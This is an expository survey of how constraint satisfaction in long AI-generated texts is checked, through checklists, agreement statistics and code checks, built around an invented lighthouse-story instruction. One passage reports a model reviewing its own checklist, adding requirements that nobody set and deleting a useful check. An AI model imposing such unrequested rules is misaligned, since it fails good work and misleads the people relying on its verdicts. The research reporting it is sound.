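# Checking whether long AI-written texts satisfy the constraints in their instructions

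## What it means for a long text to satisfy a constraint

People who ask a language model for a long text usually attach conditions, such as a certain length, an order of events, a tone that suits the readers, or a subject to avoid. The whole request is the instruction, and each condition is a constraint, meaning a stated or implied requirement that the finished text can meet or fail. *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) defines constraints as restrictions on the solution to a prompt and records a pass or a fail for each one. Satisfying the constraints is separate from writing well, so a dull story can satisfy all of them.

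These verdicts matter to both developers and users. Developers use them in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose instructions call for documents of 5 to 500 chapters, some under very specific constraints. Developers also use the verdicts in training, where a reward model scores a language model's outputs and the scores guide what it learns. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the better of two long texts, and it determines which is better by having a capable model check each segment against all the constraints. If that check is wrong, the test marks the wrong choice as correct. Users set constraints too. In *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) collected 7,523 constrained requests that real people had typed into a public chat site, with an average of 3.25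 constraints each. Someone who requests a forty-page document would often like to know that it meets the constraints before reading it all.

A long-form text is an output of roughly a thousand words or more, though researchers use different thresholds. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, set the minimum at 4,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 2,600 words. They chose that figure partly because users ask for texts of that length. From 100,000 real requests, they estimated that requests for outputs of 4,000 to 8,000 words were nearly fifteen times as common as requests with inputs of that size. Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, use much higher thresholds of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and list an earlier text-generation benchmark whose outputs average about 200 words. Findings about "long" texts therefore need to be reported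 with the texts' word counts.

### An example: the lighthouse story

Suppose a teacher gives a model this invented instruction: write a 4,000-word story in ten chapters for twelve-year-olds, with the following constraints.

- The story has 3,800 to 4,200 words.
- Every chapter opens with a date.
- The lighthouse keeper never speaks.
- The brother's debt appears before chapter 3.
- The mood darkens steadily.
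- The ending suggests, without stating, that the narrator lied.

The opening sentence carries constraints too (ten chapters, readers aged twelve), and a careful checker would add them to the list.

### Sorting constraints by logical form

For a checker, the most important difference between these requirements is the kind of evidence that shows whether each one is met. Two earlier works help sort them. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar for text constraints based on how many times something occurs and what appears at a given position. In this grammar, "somewhere" means a count above zero and "never" means a count of zero. A position can be as specific as the last sentence of the third paragraph.

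Software engineers had reached a similar list long before, while specifying how computer systems should behave over time. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, gathered 555 such specifications and found that 92% fitted a small set of patterns. The patterns include absence, existence, bounded existence (an event occurs exactly, at least or at most a set number of times), universality and precedence. Each pattern applies within a scope, the part of the program's run over which it must hold. Most of the scheme also works for stories, because a story is a sequence of passages much as a run is a sequence of states. The scheme has no pattern for the darkening mood, which needs its own category.

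| Form | In the lighthouse story | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 3,800 to 4,200 words | A total inside the range | A total outside the range |
| Somewhere | The brother's debt appears | One passage that mentions the debt | A complete reading with no mention of it |
| Everywhere | Every chapter opens with a date | Ten openings, each with a date | One opening without a date |
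| Never | The keeper never speaks | A complete reading with no speech by the keeper | One line of speech by the keeper |
| Order | The debt comes before chapter 3 | A mention in chapter 1 or 2 | No mention in chapters 1 and 2 |
| Whole-text | The mood darkens steadily; the ending suggests a lie | A judgement that draws on the story as a whole | A judgement that draws on the story as a whole |

A checker can prove that a text meets a "somewhere" constraint by quoting one passage. If the story must establish that Tom is in debt, the sentence "Tom still owed the harbour master ninety pounds" in chapter 2 is enough. No quotation can prove that a text meets a "never" constraint, such as that the keeper never speaks, because he may only nod in ten scenes and still call out a warning in an eleventh. That one warning would show that the text breaks the constraint.

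"Everywhere" and "never" constraints are similar, since a keeper who never speaks is silent in every passage. In practice, they differ in where a checker has to look. The required dates can appear in only ten places, all marked by chapter headings, but the keeper could speak in any paragraph, including in a remembered conversation or a line of dialogue with no speaker named.

The debt appears twice in the table because its constraint requires both that the debt come up and that it come up early enough. To check an order constraint, the checker has to find two things in the text and compare their positions. Here one of them is the heading of chapter 3, which is easy to find. If the teacher had written "the debt comes out before the brother leaves home", the checker would have to locate both events, and a debt revealed in chapter 2 would fail if the brother had left in chapter 1.

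Quoting a passage can neither prove nor disprove that the mood darkens steadily. A bleak paragraph in chapter 9 shows only that chapter 9 has a bleak paragraph. The checker has to compare the chapters with one another and decide whether "steadily" allows a light-hearted chapter 6 in an otherwise clear decline. The ending also requires comparison, because a hint that the narrator lied works only against something the narrator said earlier. The checker may have to connect a line in chapter 10 with one in chapter 4, and must also confirm that the text never states the lie outright.

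Under strict logic, a story can satisfy a constraint because the situation the constraint covers never arises. A story with no lighthouse keeper contains no speech by the keeper, so it obeys the constraint. Dwyer and colleagues treat a requirement as true whenever the boundaries of its scope don't occur, so a story that broke off after chapter 2 would satisfy the debt constraint without containing a debt. The conditional constraints that Butt and colleagues include among their types work the same way. "If the brother returns, he brings the dog" holds in any story where he stays away. The teacher would rightly reject all of these stories, because the instruction implies that there is a keeper and a third chapter. A checker should write such assumptions down as separate constraints.

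### Why length matters for some constraints and not for others

Extra length makes a constraint harder to check when it adds places where the deciding evidence could be. A program can check the word count as easily at 40,000 words as at 400. Ten chapters have only ten openings to check, however long the chapters are. The debt has to appear in the first two chapters, so later chapters don't affect whether that constraint is met. The keeper's silence is harder to check in a longer text, because the keeper could speak on any of the added pages.

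The risk of a false alarm grows quickly with the length of the text. Suppose a checker reads the story in 100-word passages and, in one passage out of a hundred, wrongly believes that the keeper has spoken. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n passages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a story in which the keeper never speaks, that chance is about 4% at 400 words, 33% at 4,000 and 98% at 40,000, although the checker is no worse at reading any single passage. With "somewhere" constraints, the checker can make the opposite error and wrongly pass a story, because each extra passage is another chance to see a debt that is not there. At the same error rate, searching only chapters 1 and 2, about 800 words, keeps that risk near 8% however long the rest of the story is.

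This is why it helps so much to tie each constraint to a specific part of the text. In *LongGenbench*, one task is to describe a skyscraper floor by floor. One instruction puts an aerial gym on the 34th floor, another gives floors 1 to 9 to a shopping mall, and a third places a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th up. The evaluation divides the output by floor and examines only the floors each instruction applies to, so each check is short even if the full text runs to 16,000 tokens. This design can't check constraints like the keeper's silence, which aren't tied to a particular part of the text.

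Whole-text constraints also take more work to check as a text gets longer because they require comparisons between its parts. Checking that the mood darkens from each chapter to the next takes nine comparisons in a ten-chapter story. Checking that no two chapters contradict each other takes 45, or 190 in a twenty-chapter story. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that long texts bring new kinds of demands, such as overall organisation and consistency across sections, which earlier tests with average outputs under 450 tokens left largely unexamined.

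### Other ways in which constraints differ

A constraint's logical form determines where the evidence lies. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) describes its constraints using two further distinctions, based on how much of the text a constraint covers and what it is about. A broad constraint covers large parts of the text, while a specific one covers an element that occurs once. A semantic constraint concerns content, while a stylistic one concerns tone, language or sentence structure. The debt is specific and semantic. The mood is broad and both semantic and stylistic, because events and prose can each make a story darker. A checker can often settle a semantic constraint by pointing to a fact in the text, but careful readers may disagree about whether the same page satisfies a stylistic one.

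Constraints can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit constraint is stated in the instruction, while a competent reader would infer an implicit one from the instruction, its context or its purpose. If a teacher asks for a text "for twelve-year-olds", the audience is an explicit constraint, from which most adults would infer unstated limits on vocabulary and violence. Lior and colleagues observe that the personalised requests people now make typically include explicit or implicit constraints. Two readers may disagree about whether an implicit constraint exists, even before anyone checks the text.

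A text can also satisfy a constraint in part. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: "yes" for a constraint that the response clearly satisfies, "no" for one that it clearly violates or ignores, and "partial" for incomplete satisfaction. The "partial" label suits some logical forms better than others. If the teacher wants a date at the head of every chapter, a story with dates on nine chapters out of ten clearly does most of what was asked. If the keeper must never speak, it is less clear that a story in which he speaks once partly satisfies the constraint. Both stories fail under the pass-or-fail scheme of Butt and colleagues. Either scheme can work if the checker chooses it before seeing the texts.

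### Who gives the verdict, and how to measure agreement

A verdict can come from a program, a person or a language model. Programs check the word count and similar constraints, and IFEval, a widely used benchmark, includes only constraints that can be verified objectively. A person or a language model has to read the text to check the keeper's silence or the darkening mood. A model judge is a language model that receives the instruction and the text and decides whether the text meets a constraint, or how good the text is. Researchers test whether a model judge can be trusted by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts they treat as correct, which usually come from human annotators.

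Counting how often two sets of verdicts match can be a very misleading way to compare them when most of the verdicts are the same. Lee and colleagues had human annotators assign gold labels to 653 constraints: 555 "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". A judge that always answered "yes" would match 85% of these labels.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement p and the agreement pₑ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, and computes

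κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The statistician Martin Bland (2008), in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, gives made-up figures that fit the lighthouse story well. Suppose two readers each check 100 stories for speech by the keeper, and each reports speech in 20 and silence in 80. They agree on speech in 10 stories and on silence in 70, so p = 0.80. By chance they would both report speech in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the stories and both report silence in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so pₑ = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, much lower than the raw agreement of 80%. If the second reader instead reported silence every time, the two would still agree on 80 stories, but chance agreement would also be 0.80 and kappa would fall to zero, as it does for the judge that always answers "yes".

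Kappa also has a weakness: Bland shows that it drops when one label is rare, even if the raters are just as accurate as before. This matters here because most constraints in a typical set are satisfied. Suppose two readers make mistakes independently and are each right 90% of the time, whatever the true answer. Bland's formula gives a kappa of 0.64 when the texts satisfy half of the constraints and 0.48 when they satisfy 85%. A modest kappa may therefore reflect lopsided labels as well as careless reading, so it helps to see the label counts next to it. The labels in *MCJudgeBench* were lopsided too, but its three annotators still agreed well, with pairwise kappas from 0.81 to 0.93 on the tenth of the instances that all three labelled. However, Lee and colleagues did not choose their tasks for length, so those figures are weak evidence about how far people would agree on a 4,000-word story.

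## Turning an instruction into a list of constraints to check

A checklist, which many researchers call a rubric, divides an instruction's constraints into separate yes-or-no questions. The checklist matters as much as the reading, because readers can agree closely on every question and still overlook a requirement that no question covers.

### Six steps, applied to the lighthouse story

1. Mark every requirement. Any phrase that a text could fail to honour counts, and so do assumptions such as the keeper's existence. The opening's "4,000-word" and the later range of 3,800 to 4,200 words are one requirement, so they get one entry.
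2. Split compound requirements. One rule of thumb, from the prompts in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), is to split at "and", "with" and "while". The ending that "suggests, without stating" the lie becomes two entries, since a writer can fail by giving no hint or by giving the secret away.
3. Resolve references. "The brother" could be the narrator's or the keeper's. The checker asks the teacher or, failing that, writes down the chosen reading. Each entry should make sense to someone who sees it alone.
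4. Record scope and conditions. The debt has to appear in chapter 1 or 2, while the keeper's silence covers every scene, including memories. In a rule such as "if the brother returns, he brings the dog", the "if" stays in the question.
5. Write each entry as a question with a pass boundary. The boundary settles borderline cases before anyone reads a story, for example whether a written note counts as speech.
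6. Test the list on texts already known to be good or bad.

For the lighthouse story, the first five steps give ten questions. One checker chose the boundaries, and the teacher might move some of them.

| Question | Where to look | Pass boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the story have 3,800 to 4,200 words? | Whole text | Headings and dates count |
| 2. Does it have exactly ten chapters? | Chapter headings | A prologue counts as a chapter |
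| 3. Does every chapter open with a date? | First line of each chapter | "3 March" passes; "the next morning" fails |
| 4. Does a lighthouse keeper appear? | Whole text | He must be present in at least one scene |
| 5. Does the keeper stay silent? | Every scene, including memories | Nods and written notes pass; one spoken word fails |
| 6. Does the reader learn that the narrator's brother is in debt? | Chapters 1 and 2 | A vague mention of money trouble fails |
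| 7. Does the mood darken steadily? | All ten chapters, in order | One lighter chapter passes; two fail |
| 8. Does the ending hint that the narrator lied? | Chapter 10, read against earlier chapters | The hint must concern something the narrator said earlier |
| 9. Does the story leave the lie unstated? | Whole text | Another character's suspicion passes; a confession fails |
| 10. Does the story suit twelve-year-olds? | Whole text | Limits on vocabulary and violence that the teacher has agreed |

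To test this list, the checker needs a story that the teacher has accepted and some copies of it, each with one planted fault. The accepted story should get ten yeses. A copy in which the keeper shouts a warning in chapter 9 should fail only question 5. If the accepted story fails a question, either the boundary is too strict or the requirement was never in the instruction. If a faulty copy gets ten yeses, a question is missing or too loose.

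### When splitting changes the meaning

Splitting at every "while" can go wrong. Suppose the teacher adds that in one scene the brother admits his debt while the keeper mends a net. A mechanical split produces two questions, whether the brother admits the debt and whether the keeper mends a net. A story with the confession in chapter 2 and the net in chapter 7 gets two yeses, although the scene the teacher wanted isn't there. If A(s) means that the brother confesses in scene s, and B(s) that the keeper mends a net in scene s, the teacher requires

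∃s [A(s) ∧ B(s)],

that is, some scene with both. The two questions together establish only ∃s A(s) ∧ ∃s B(s), some scene with the one and some scene with the other.

Splitting a ban makes the list too strict instead. "The brother and the keeper never share a scene" would become two bans, one on each character appearing at all, and almost any lighthouse story would fail. Splitting "either a storm or a shipwreck" is also too strict, because a story needs only one of them. Requirements that hold everywhere are safe to split. For example, "every chapter opens with a date and a place name" is true exactly when every chapter opens with a date and every chapter opens with a place name.

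Before splitting an instruction into narrower questions, a checker can ask whether a text could pass all of them and still disappoint the person who wrote the instruction, or fail one and still be fine. If so, the checker should judge the text by a single question about the whole instruction. The narrower questions are still useful for noting what went wrong.

### InFoBench and the ratio of requirements followed

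*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. A subject expert wrote the questions for each instruction, and a second expert reviewed them, until both found every question clear and indivisible. One instruction, which became eight questions, calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow the reviews. If even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is "no".

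The score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR. If instruction i has mᵢ questions, and rᵢⱼ is 1 when the answer to its question j is yes and 0 when it is no, then

DRFR = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ.

This is a satisfaction rate, the share of all constraints in the benchmark that the responses met. Because it pools every question, an instruction with eight questions has four times the weight of an instruction with two. The way an expert splits an instruction also determines how much each mistake lowers the score. Three of the eight hotel questions concern the summary (whether it exists, whether it has two sentences, whether it captures the reviews), so a response that omits only the summary scores 5/8, or 62.5%. A response that omits only the "CUSTOMER" labels also makes one mistake, but scores 7/8, or 87.5%. Scoring rules can account for dependencies between questions only if the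 list records them.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the questions help people agree. Three language-processing experts rated five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. For each pair of models, the researchers worked out which one each expert's ratings favoured. Agreement on these preferences, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.284 with the overall scores and 0.532 with the questions. Some of the gain may come from the order, since the experts already knew the responses when they reached the questions. All three experts also worked from the same lists, so their agreement isn't evidence that the lists were complete. The study didn't select its tasks for length, and the hotel instruction calls for only twelve sentences.

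Finer lists might do better still. *DIALEVAL* (2026) reports an average of 5.4 items for each of InFoBench's harder instructions, compared with 4.2 under a coarser split. Its verdicts matched the human majority in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.9% for InFoBench's own model judge. But *DIALEVAL* also applied different standards to different types of item, exact for numbers and looser for content, so the improvement can't be attributed to finer splitting alone. The paper also warns that finer lists need firm measures to keep the items independent.

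### Extracting constraints from real requests

Experts are rarely available to write checking questions for everyday requests, so Lior and colleagues used models to list the constraints for *WILDIFEVAL*. They took the first message of each conversation in a large public chat log and removed messages that were toxic, not in English or about coding. One model then estimated how likely each remaining message was to contain constraints, and the researchers kept the top 10%. GPT-4o separated each of these requests into a task, any background material and a list of constraints, following five worked examples. The researchers dropped requests with more than eight constraints, which probably removed some of the requests most relevant here, since a detailed request for a long document can easily have more than eight. The responses they later tested were limited to 1,000 tokens, which is too short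 to count as long-form.

A further model sorted the constraints into eight types:

- things to include or avoid
- focus or emphasis
- format and structure
- length
- style and tone
- persona or role
- general quality, such as accuracy
- edits to a text that the user supplies

The first two were the most common. Checking only length and format, which programs handle well, would therefore miss much of what people request.

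Human experts rated the extracted lists for random samples of 100 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Lior and colleagues report averages of 4.71 for correctness, 4.64 for completeness and 4.77 for independence. These are good scores, but an average doesn't show how many constraints are missing, and the dataset's published examples contain clear faults. One user wanted a story about a man who wakes up as his wife, covering only the first hour after waking. The list includes the requests for dialogue and detail but omits the time limit. Another user wanted photo descriptions of more than 150 words, but no item mentions the length. A list for a study plan repeats a constraint, with one item allowing only the listed courses and another forbidding unlisted ones. In one of the worked examples, a user's wish for a very catchy chorus became "The song may have a very catchy chorus", which any song would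 satisfy.

Separating the task from the constraints also leaves some requirements off the list. One user asked for a poem about a puppy who is nervous about adoption but comes to love his family. That plot went into the task description, so the list covers the sixteen lines, the black spots and the dialogue but not the puppy's change of heart. A list for checking a whole text should include the task too, as the InFoBench questions do.

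For *XIFBench* (2025), two annotators independently reviewed the extracted requirements for a 10% sample of instructions. Among other things, they checked whether the instruction states each requirement explicitly. This check catches invented requirements. To find missing ones, someone has to go through the instruction phrase by phrase and compare it with the list.

Some benchmark builders also remove real constraints on purpose. *SEQUOR* (2026) excludes constraints that models tend to meet without being told, as well as subjective ones such as "Write a creative response". That makes sense for separating strong models from weak ones, but the teacher still wants to know whether the mood darkens, even if the answer is subjective.

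### Checklists written by people and by models

Most comparisons of human and model-written checklists measure how often a model judge agrees with people about which of two responses is better. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, favouring difficult ones, such as those where the worse response was much longer or better formatted. Two annotators independently wrote a checklist for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged these into a final list of two to ten yes-or-no items. Judges were 27 percentage points less accurate at picking the better response with model-written checklists than with the human ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models often failing to list unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

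They also compared the lists item by item. Recall is the share of human items that at least one generated item matches, and the hallucination rate is the share of generated items that match no human item. Both measures treat the human list as complete, so a sensible generated item counts as a hallucination if the annotators overlooked that requirement. The gap is good evidence that models write worse lists for choosing between responses, but weaker evidence about checking constraints, because only 8.8% of the pairs came from the instruction-following category.

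Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a poor checklist can be worse than none. On 350 pairs of responses, GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a checklist and 42.9% with one it had written from the instruction alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when it could see sample responses while writing the checklist. The researchers then refined the checklists repeatedly. If more than two of eight sample responses satisfied an item, a model split it into narrower ones. They discarded items that overlapped with others or that favoured a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. With these changes and weights that accounted for related items, accuracy reached 73.3%.

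This method is risky for constraint checking because it is designed to find items that separate responses. If every sample story has ten chapters, the chapter count doesn't separate them, but it is still a constraint. Splitting that constraint until some stories fail would add requirements that the teacher never set. The filter could also discard a valid word limit if the stronger model happened to break it more often.

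Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, ran a test closer to constraint checking. They built 12 synthetic cloud-computing systems with known security problems and collected 72 reports on them, 24 correct and 48 with a single flaw. A report passed only if a model judge answered yes to every check. With six hand-written checks for each system, the judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports and rejected every flawed one. With twelve checks written by a model, Claude Opus 5.5, it also rejected every flawed report but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Two other judges gave similar results, passing 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports with the hand-written checks and 0% to 4.2% with the generated ones. Presenting the same checks as a paragraph or as 1-to-5 scales made little difference.

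Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access when the task was only to report the problem. The number of checks alone doesn't explain why the generated list was so strict. With only four of the generated checks, just 20.8% of correct reports passed, while extending the hand-written list from two checks to six raised the share of flaws caught from 52.1% to 100% without failing any more correct reports.

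Still, small errors add up when a text must pass every check. If each of the ten lighthouse questions wrongly failed 5% of good stories, and these errors were independent, only about 60% of good stories (0.95¹⁰) would pass all ten, even though no single question would look faulty.

The hand-written checks had an advantage because the researchers wrote them knowing which flaws they had planted. The models that wrote and applied checks also all came from one company. But the problem recurred on RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection of summaries and answers based on short source texts. Ten generic checks passed 41% of the responses that annotators had judged faithful to their sources, whereas a judge giving a free-form verdict passed 81%. Over half of the faithful answers to questions failed a check that forbade conclusions beyond the source, although the annotators had accepted such light inference.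 The effect was smaller on a second human-labelled collection, which contained summaries of conversations.

### How faults in a checklist affect results

Each kind of fault distorts the results differently. The table starts from the ten lighthouse questions and changes one thing at a time.

| Fault | Example | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Missed constraint | No question about the keeper's silence | A story that breaks only this rule scores 9 out of 9 |
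| Invented constraint | "Does the story end with a moral?" | A story that meets every real constraint but has no moral scores 10 out of 11 |
| Duplicate | "Does the keeper stay silent?" and "Is the keeper's dialogue absent?" | One spoken line costs two points, for 9 out of 11 |
| Vague item | "Is the keeper handled well?" | Readers disagree, and the score depends on who reads |
| Item stricter than the instruction | "Does the keeper never communicate?" | A nod is enough to fail a good story |

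A constraint missing from the list is the hardest error to notice, because it only makes scores look better. Invented or overly strict items are easier to spot, because nearly every text fails them, including texts the teacher likes. Duplicate items tend to get identical answers across many texts, but so can two separate constraints that writers usually meet or miss together.

Overall accuracy can hide these faults. When a larger set of reports was checked with one of Asgari and colleagues' generated lists, 5.6% of correct reports passed and 98.6% of flawed ones failed. Those rates give 89% accuracy on a test set where nine in ten reports are flawed, but 52%, about the same as guessing, on one with equal numbers of correct and flawed reports. Evaluations should always report the two rates separately.

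To trace errors to particular checks, Asgari and colleagues count each failed text as one unit and divide it equally among the checks it failed. This equals the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing out the result of a joint effort. Shares from bad texts count as credit, and shares from good texts count as blame. If a bad story fails checks 5 and 9, each gets half a unit of credit. If it fails only check 5, that check gets the whole unit, and removing it would let the story pass. A check that receives blame needs to be rewritten or removed.

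Having a model review its own list of checks made the list worse in this study. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus, the share of correct reports that passed under the hand-written checks fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mostly because the model added requirements for advice on fixing the problems. In another list, the model deleted a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, calling it vague. Without that question, the share of reports caught for omissions nobody had planned for fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. A broad question can be worth keeping if no narrower one catches the same omissions.

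Tests that the model wrote for itself didn't reveal the problem, because it had written its "good" examples to the same mistaken standard as the list. Its judge agreed with the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 test reports, but the list still failed 94% of the reports that were actually correct. One revision based on 36 reports with correct pass-or-fail labels raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to over 80%, and the list still caught every flaw it had caught before. For the lighthouse checklist, a few stories that the teacher has accepted or rejected would probably help more than another round of automatic review.

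## Checking constraints with code

A code check is a program that decides whether a text meets a constraint, without a judgement by a person or a model. It can answer some of the questions on a finished checklist. It takes very little compute, even on a long text, and gives the same result every time. However, it only tests the characters in the text, so someone has to make sure that the test matches the question on the checklist.

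### What a program can decide

Most code checks combine four operations:

- counting words, sentences, paragraphs or uses of a term
- searching for a required or forbidden phrase
- parsing, which means dividing the text at its headings or other markers
- comparing positions, such as whether a name first appears before the heading of chapter 3

Together these cover every logical form except the whole-text constraints, as long as the thing being checked has a fixed written form. Much of what the lighthouse list covers has no such form, so code can settle only the first three questions, on the word count, the ten chapters and the dates.

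Searches can help a reader with the next three questions. A program can search chapters 1 and 2 for "debt" and "owed". But the text may say that the brother "borrowed ninety pounds and never paid it back", so the debt may be there even if the search finds nothing, and a hit may concern someone else's debt. To check the keeper's silence, a program can list every paragraph that contains both the word "keeper" and a quotation mark. The list would miss a line he speaks in a paragraph that calls him only "the old man". The last four questions, on the mood, the ending and the audience, need a reader.

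### IFEval and its two scores

The usual starting point for code checks is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They built it because human evaluation was slow and expensive and model judges could be biased. They listed 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using a keyword at least three times or avoiding commas. They attached one to three of these to each basic request, used a model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand. This produced 541 prompts, most of which call for short answers.

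Each response gets two scores. The strict score comes from checking the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail good answers. For example, a model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put "I do like the cake" in bold. Markdown, the plain-text notation that models use for headings and emphasis, marks bold text with asterisks on either side, so an exact search no longer finds the full phrase.

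The loose score allows for this. The program makes eight versions of the response, the original and one for each combination of three edits: removing the emphasis marks, removing the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line (often "Hope it helps."). The response passes if any version passes.

In the original test, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions under strict scoring and 85.37% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, followed 55.76% and 59.11%. GPT-4 followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts under strict scoring. This figure is lower because a prompt fails if the model misses any one of its instructions.

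Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can pass responses that break a length limit. If a lighthouse story has 4,210 words and its last line has 15, deleting that line brings the story to 4,195, under the teacher's maximum. Deleting the last line can also remove a forbidden word. But it can't supply a missing keyword or bring a short text up to its minimum length, so it makes sense to use loose scoring for required phrases and strict scoring for upper limits and bans.

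Later benchmarks extend the method. IFBench, from 2025, has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, still gives both strict and loose scores, but it gives zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints the response meets. Long texts need a rule like this because a model can reach the word count by repeating one phrase.

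### A worked example: does every chapter open with a date?

This short program answers question 3 on the lighthouse list.

```
HEADING = a line with only "Chapter" and a numeral
DATE    = a numeral from 1 to 31, a space, a month's name

chapters = the stretch of text after each HEADING
if there are no chapters: return "cannot decide"
for each chapter:
    opening = its first line that is not blank
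    if opening does not start with DATE: return "fail"
return "pass"
```

The "cannot decide" line is easy to forget. Without it, a program that found no chapters would return "pass" because it had nothing to test. Similarly, a story with no keeper technically obeys the rule that the keeper never speaks.

The table shows what happens when a story differs slightly from what the programmer expected. Every detail it doesn't mention is correct.

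| In the story | Program's verdict | Right verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every heading has Markdown marks, as in `## Chapter 1` | Cannot decide | Pass | Remove the marks first |
| Chapter 4 opens with `**3 March**` | Fail | Pass | Remove the marks first |
| Chapter 4 opens with "March 3rd" | Fail | Pass | Accept more date formats |
| Chapter 4 opens with "3 Marchmont Road was dark" | Pass | Fail | Require a space or punctuation after the month |
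| The seventh heading is "Chapter Seven", and that chapter has no date | Pass | Fail | Accept numbers in words |
| Every date is in the heading, as in "Chapter 4: 3 March" | Cannot decide | The teacher must say | Write the answer into the pass boundary |

The "Chapter Seven" case is the most worrying because nothing seems to have gone wrong. The program doesn't recognise the heading, so it treats chapter 7 as part of chapter 6 and never tests its opening. Counting the chapters with the same heading rule can catch this, because the count would be nine instead of ten and someone would then look at the headings.

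### Counting words and scoring length

Even a word count depends on how the program splits the text. "The keeper's well-worn coat" has four words if the program splits at spaces and six if it also splits at apostrophes and hyphens. Splitting at spaces also counts stray Markdown symbols, which no reader would see as words. With a limit of 4,200 words, a story that has 4,195 words and ten headings beginning with `##` would be counted as 4,205 words and fail.

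The most thorough study of length instructions is by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*. They combined 360 tasks with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three ways of setting the limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for 10,800 prompts in all. For the Chinese tasks they counted characters instead of words. They first compute the length deviation,

LD = (actual length − target length) / target length,

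and then, for "equal to" prompts, turn it into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the text is too short,
score = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is long enough or too long.

The score falls faster for texts that are too short than for texts that are too long, because a user can cut extra words more easily than supply missing ones. With a target of 4,000 words, a text of 2,000 words scores 8 and a text of 6,000 scores 37. A text of 3,800 words scores 78 and one of 4,200 scores 90, although both fully meet the lighthouse teacher's length requirement. A graded score is useful for comparing models, but when an instruction gives a range, the code should check whether the text falls inside it.

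On "equal to" prompts, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60, the score given to a text that is about 10% too short or 26% too long. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 75.4. Scores were much higher on "at most" prompts, where 19 models passed 90. However, a model that habitually stops early will meet most maximums anyway. These averages also mix short and long texts, since six of the ten targets are below 1,000 words. The researchers report that most models handled short targets reasonably well but got sharply worse beyond a certain length.

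### When the check is wrong

Published checks contain mistakes too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists several from IFEval. One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but the checking function could count only the letters a to z. In other cases, the prompt contradicted the checker's settings. Another prompt required the model to repeat word for word a sentence that contained commas, but also to use no commas, so no response could have passed.

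Code checks seem to reject good work more often than they accept bad work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based programs accept are correct. But these programs accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and just 35% to 58% on general science questions. Minor settings make a big difference. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the correct ones, and for one configuration nearly all the errors came from spaces and punctuation. These rates are for short answers and don't carry over to stories, but bold dates and unusual headings also cause code to reject correct work.

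People also tend to blame the model first when a check is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects that researchers found in their own checks while building a set of programming tasks. Of these, 24 failed correct work and 2 passed incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. False passes may be undercounted here, because people usually investigate unexpected failures but not unexpected passes.

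Their remedies also work for prose. They ran a known good solution through the checks and looked for suspiciously similar failures. The accepted lighthouse story and its faulty copies, which test the checklist, can also test the program. If stories from five different models all fail at chapter 1, the program may well be wrong, although the models may share a fault.

### Building long tasks for code to check

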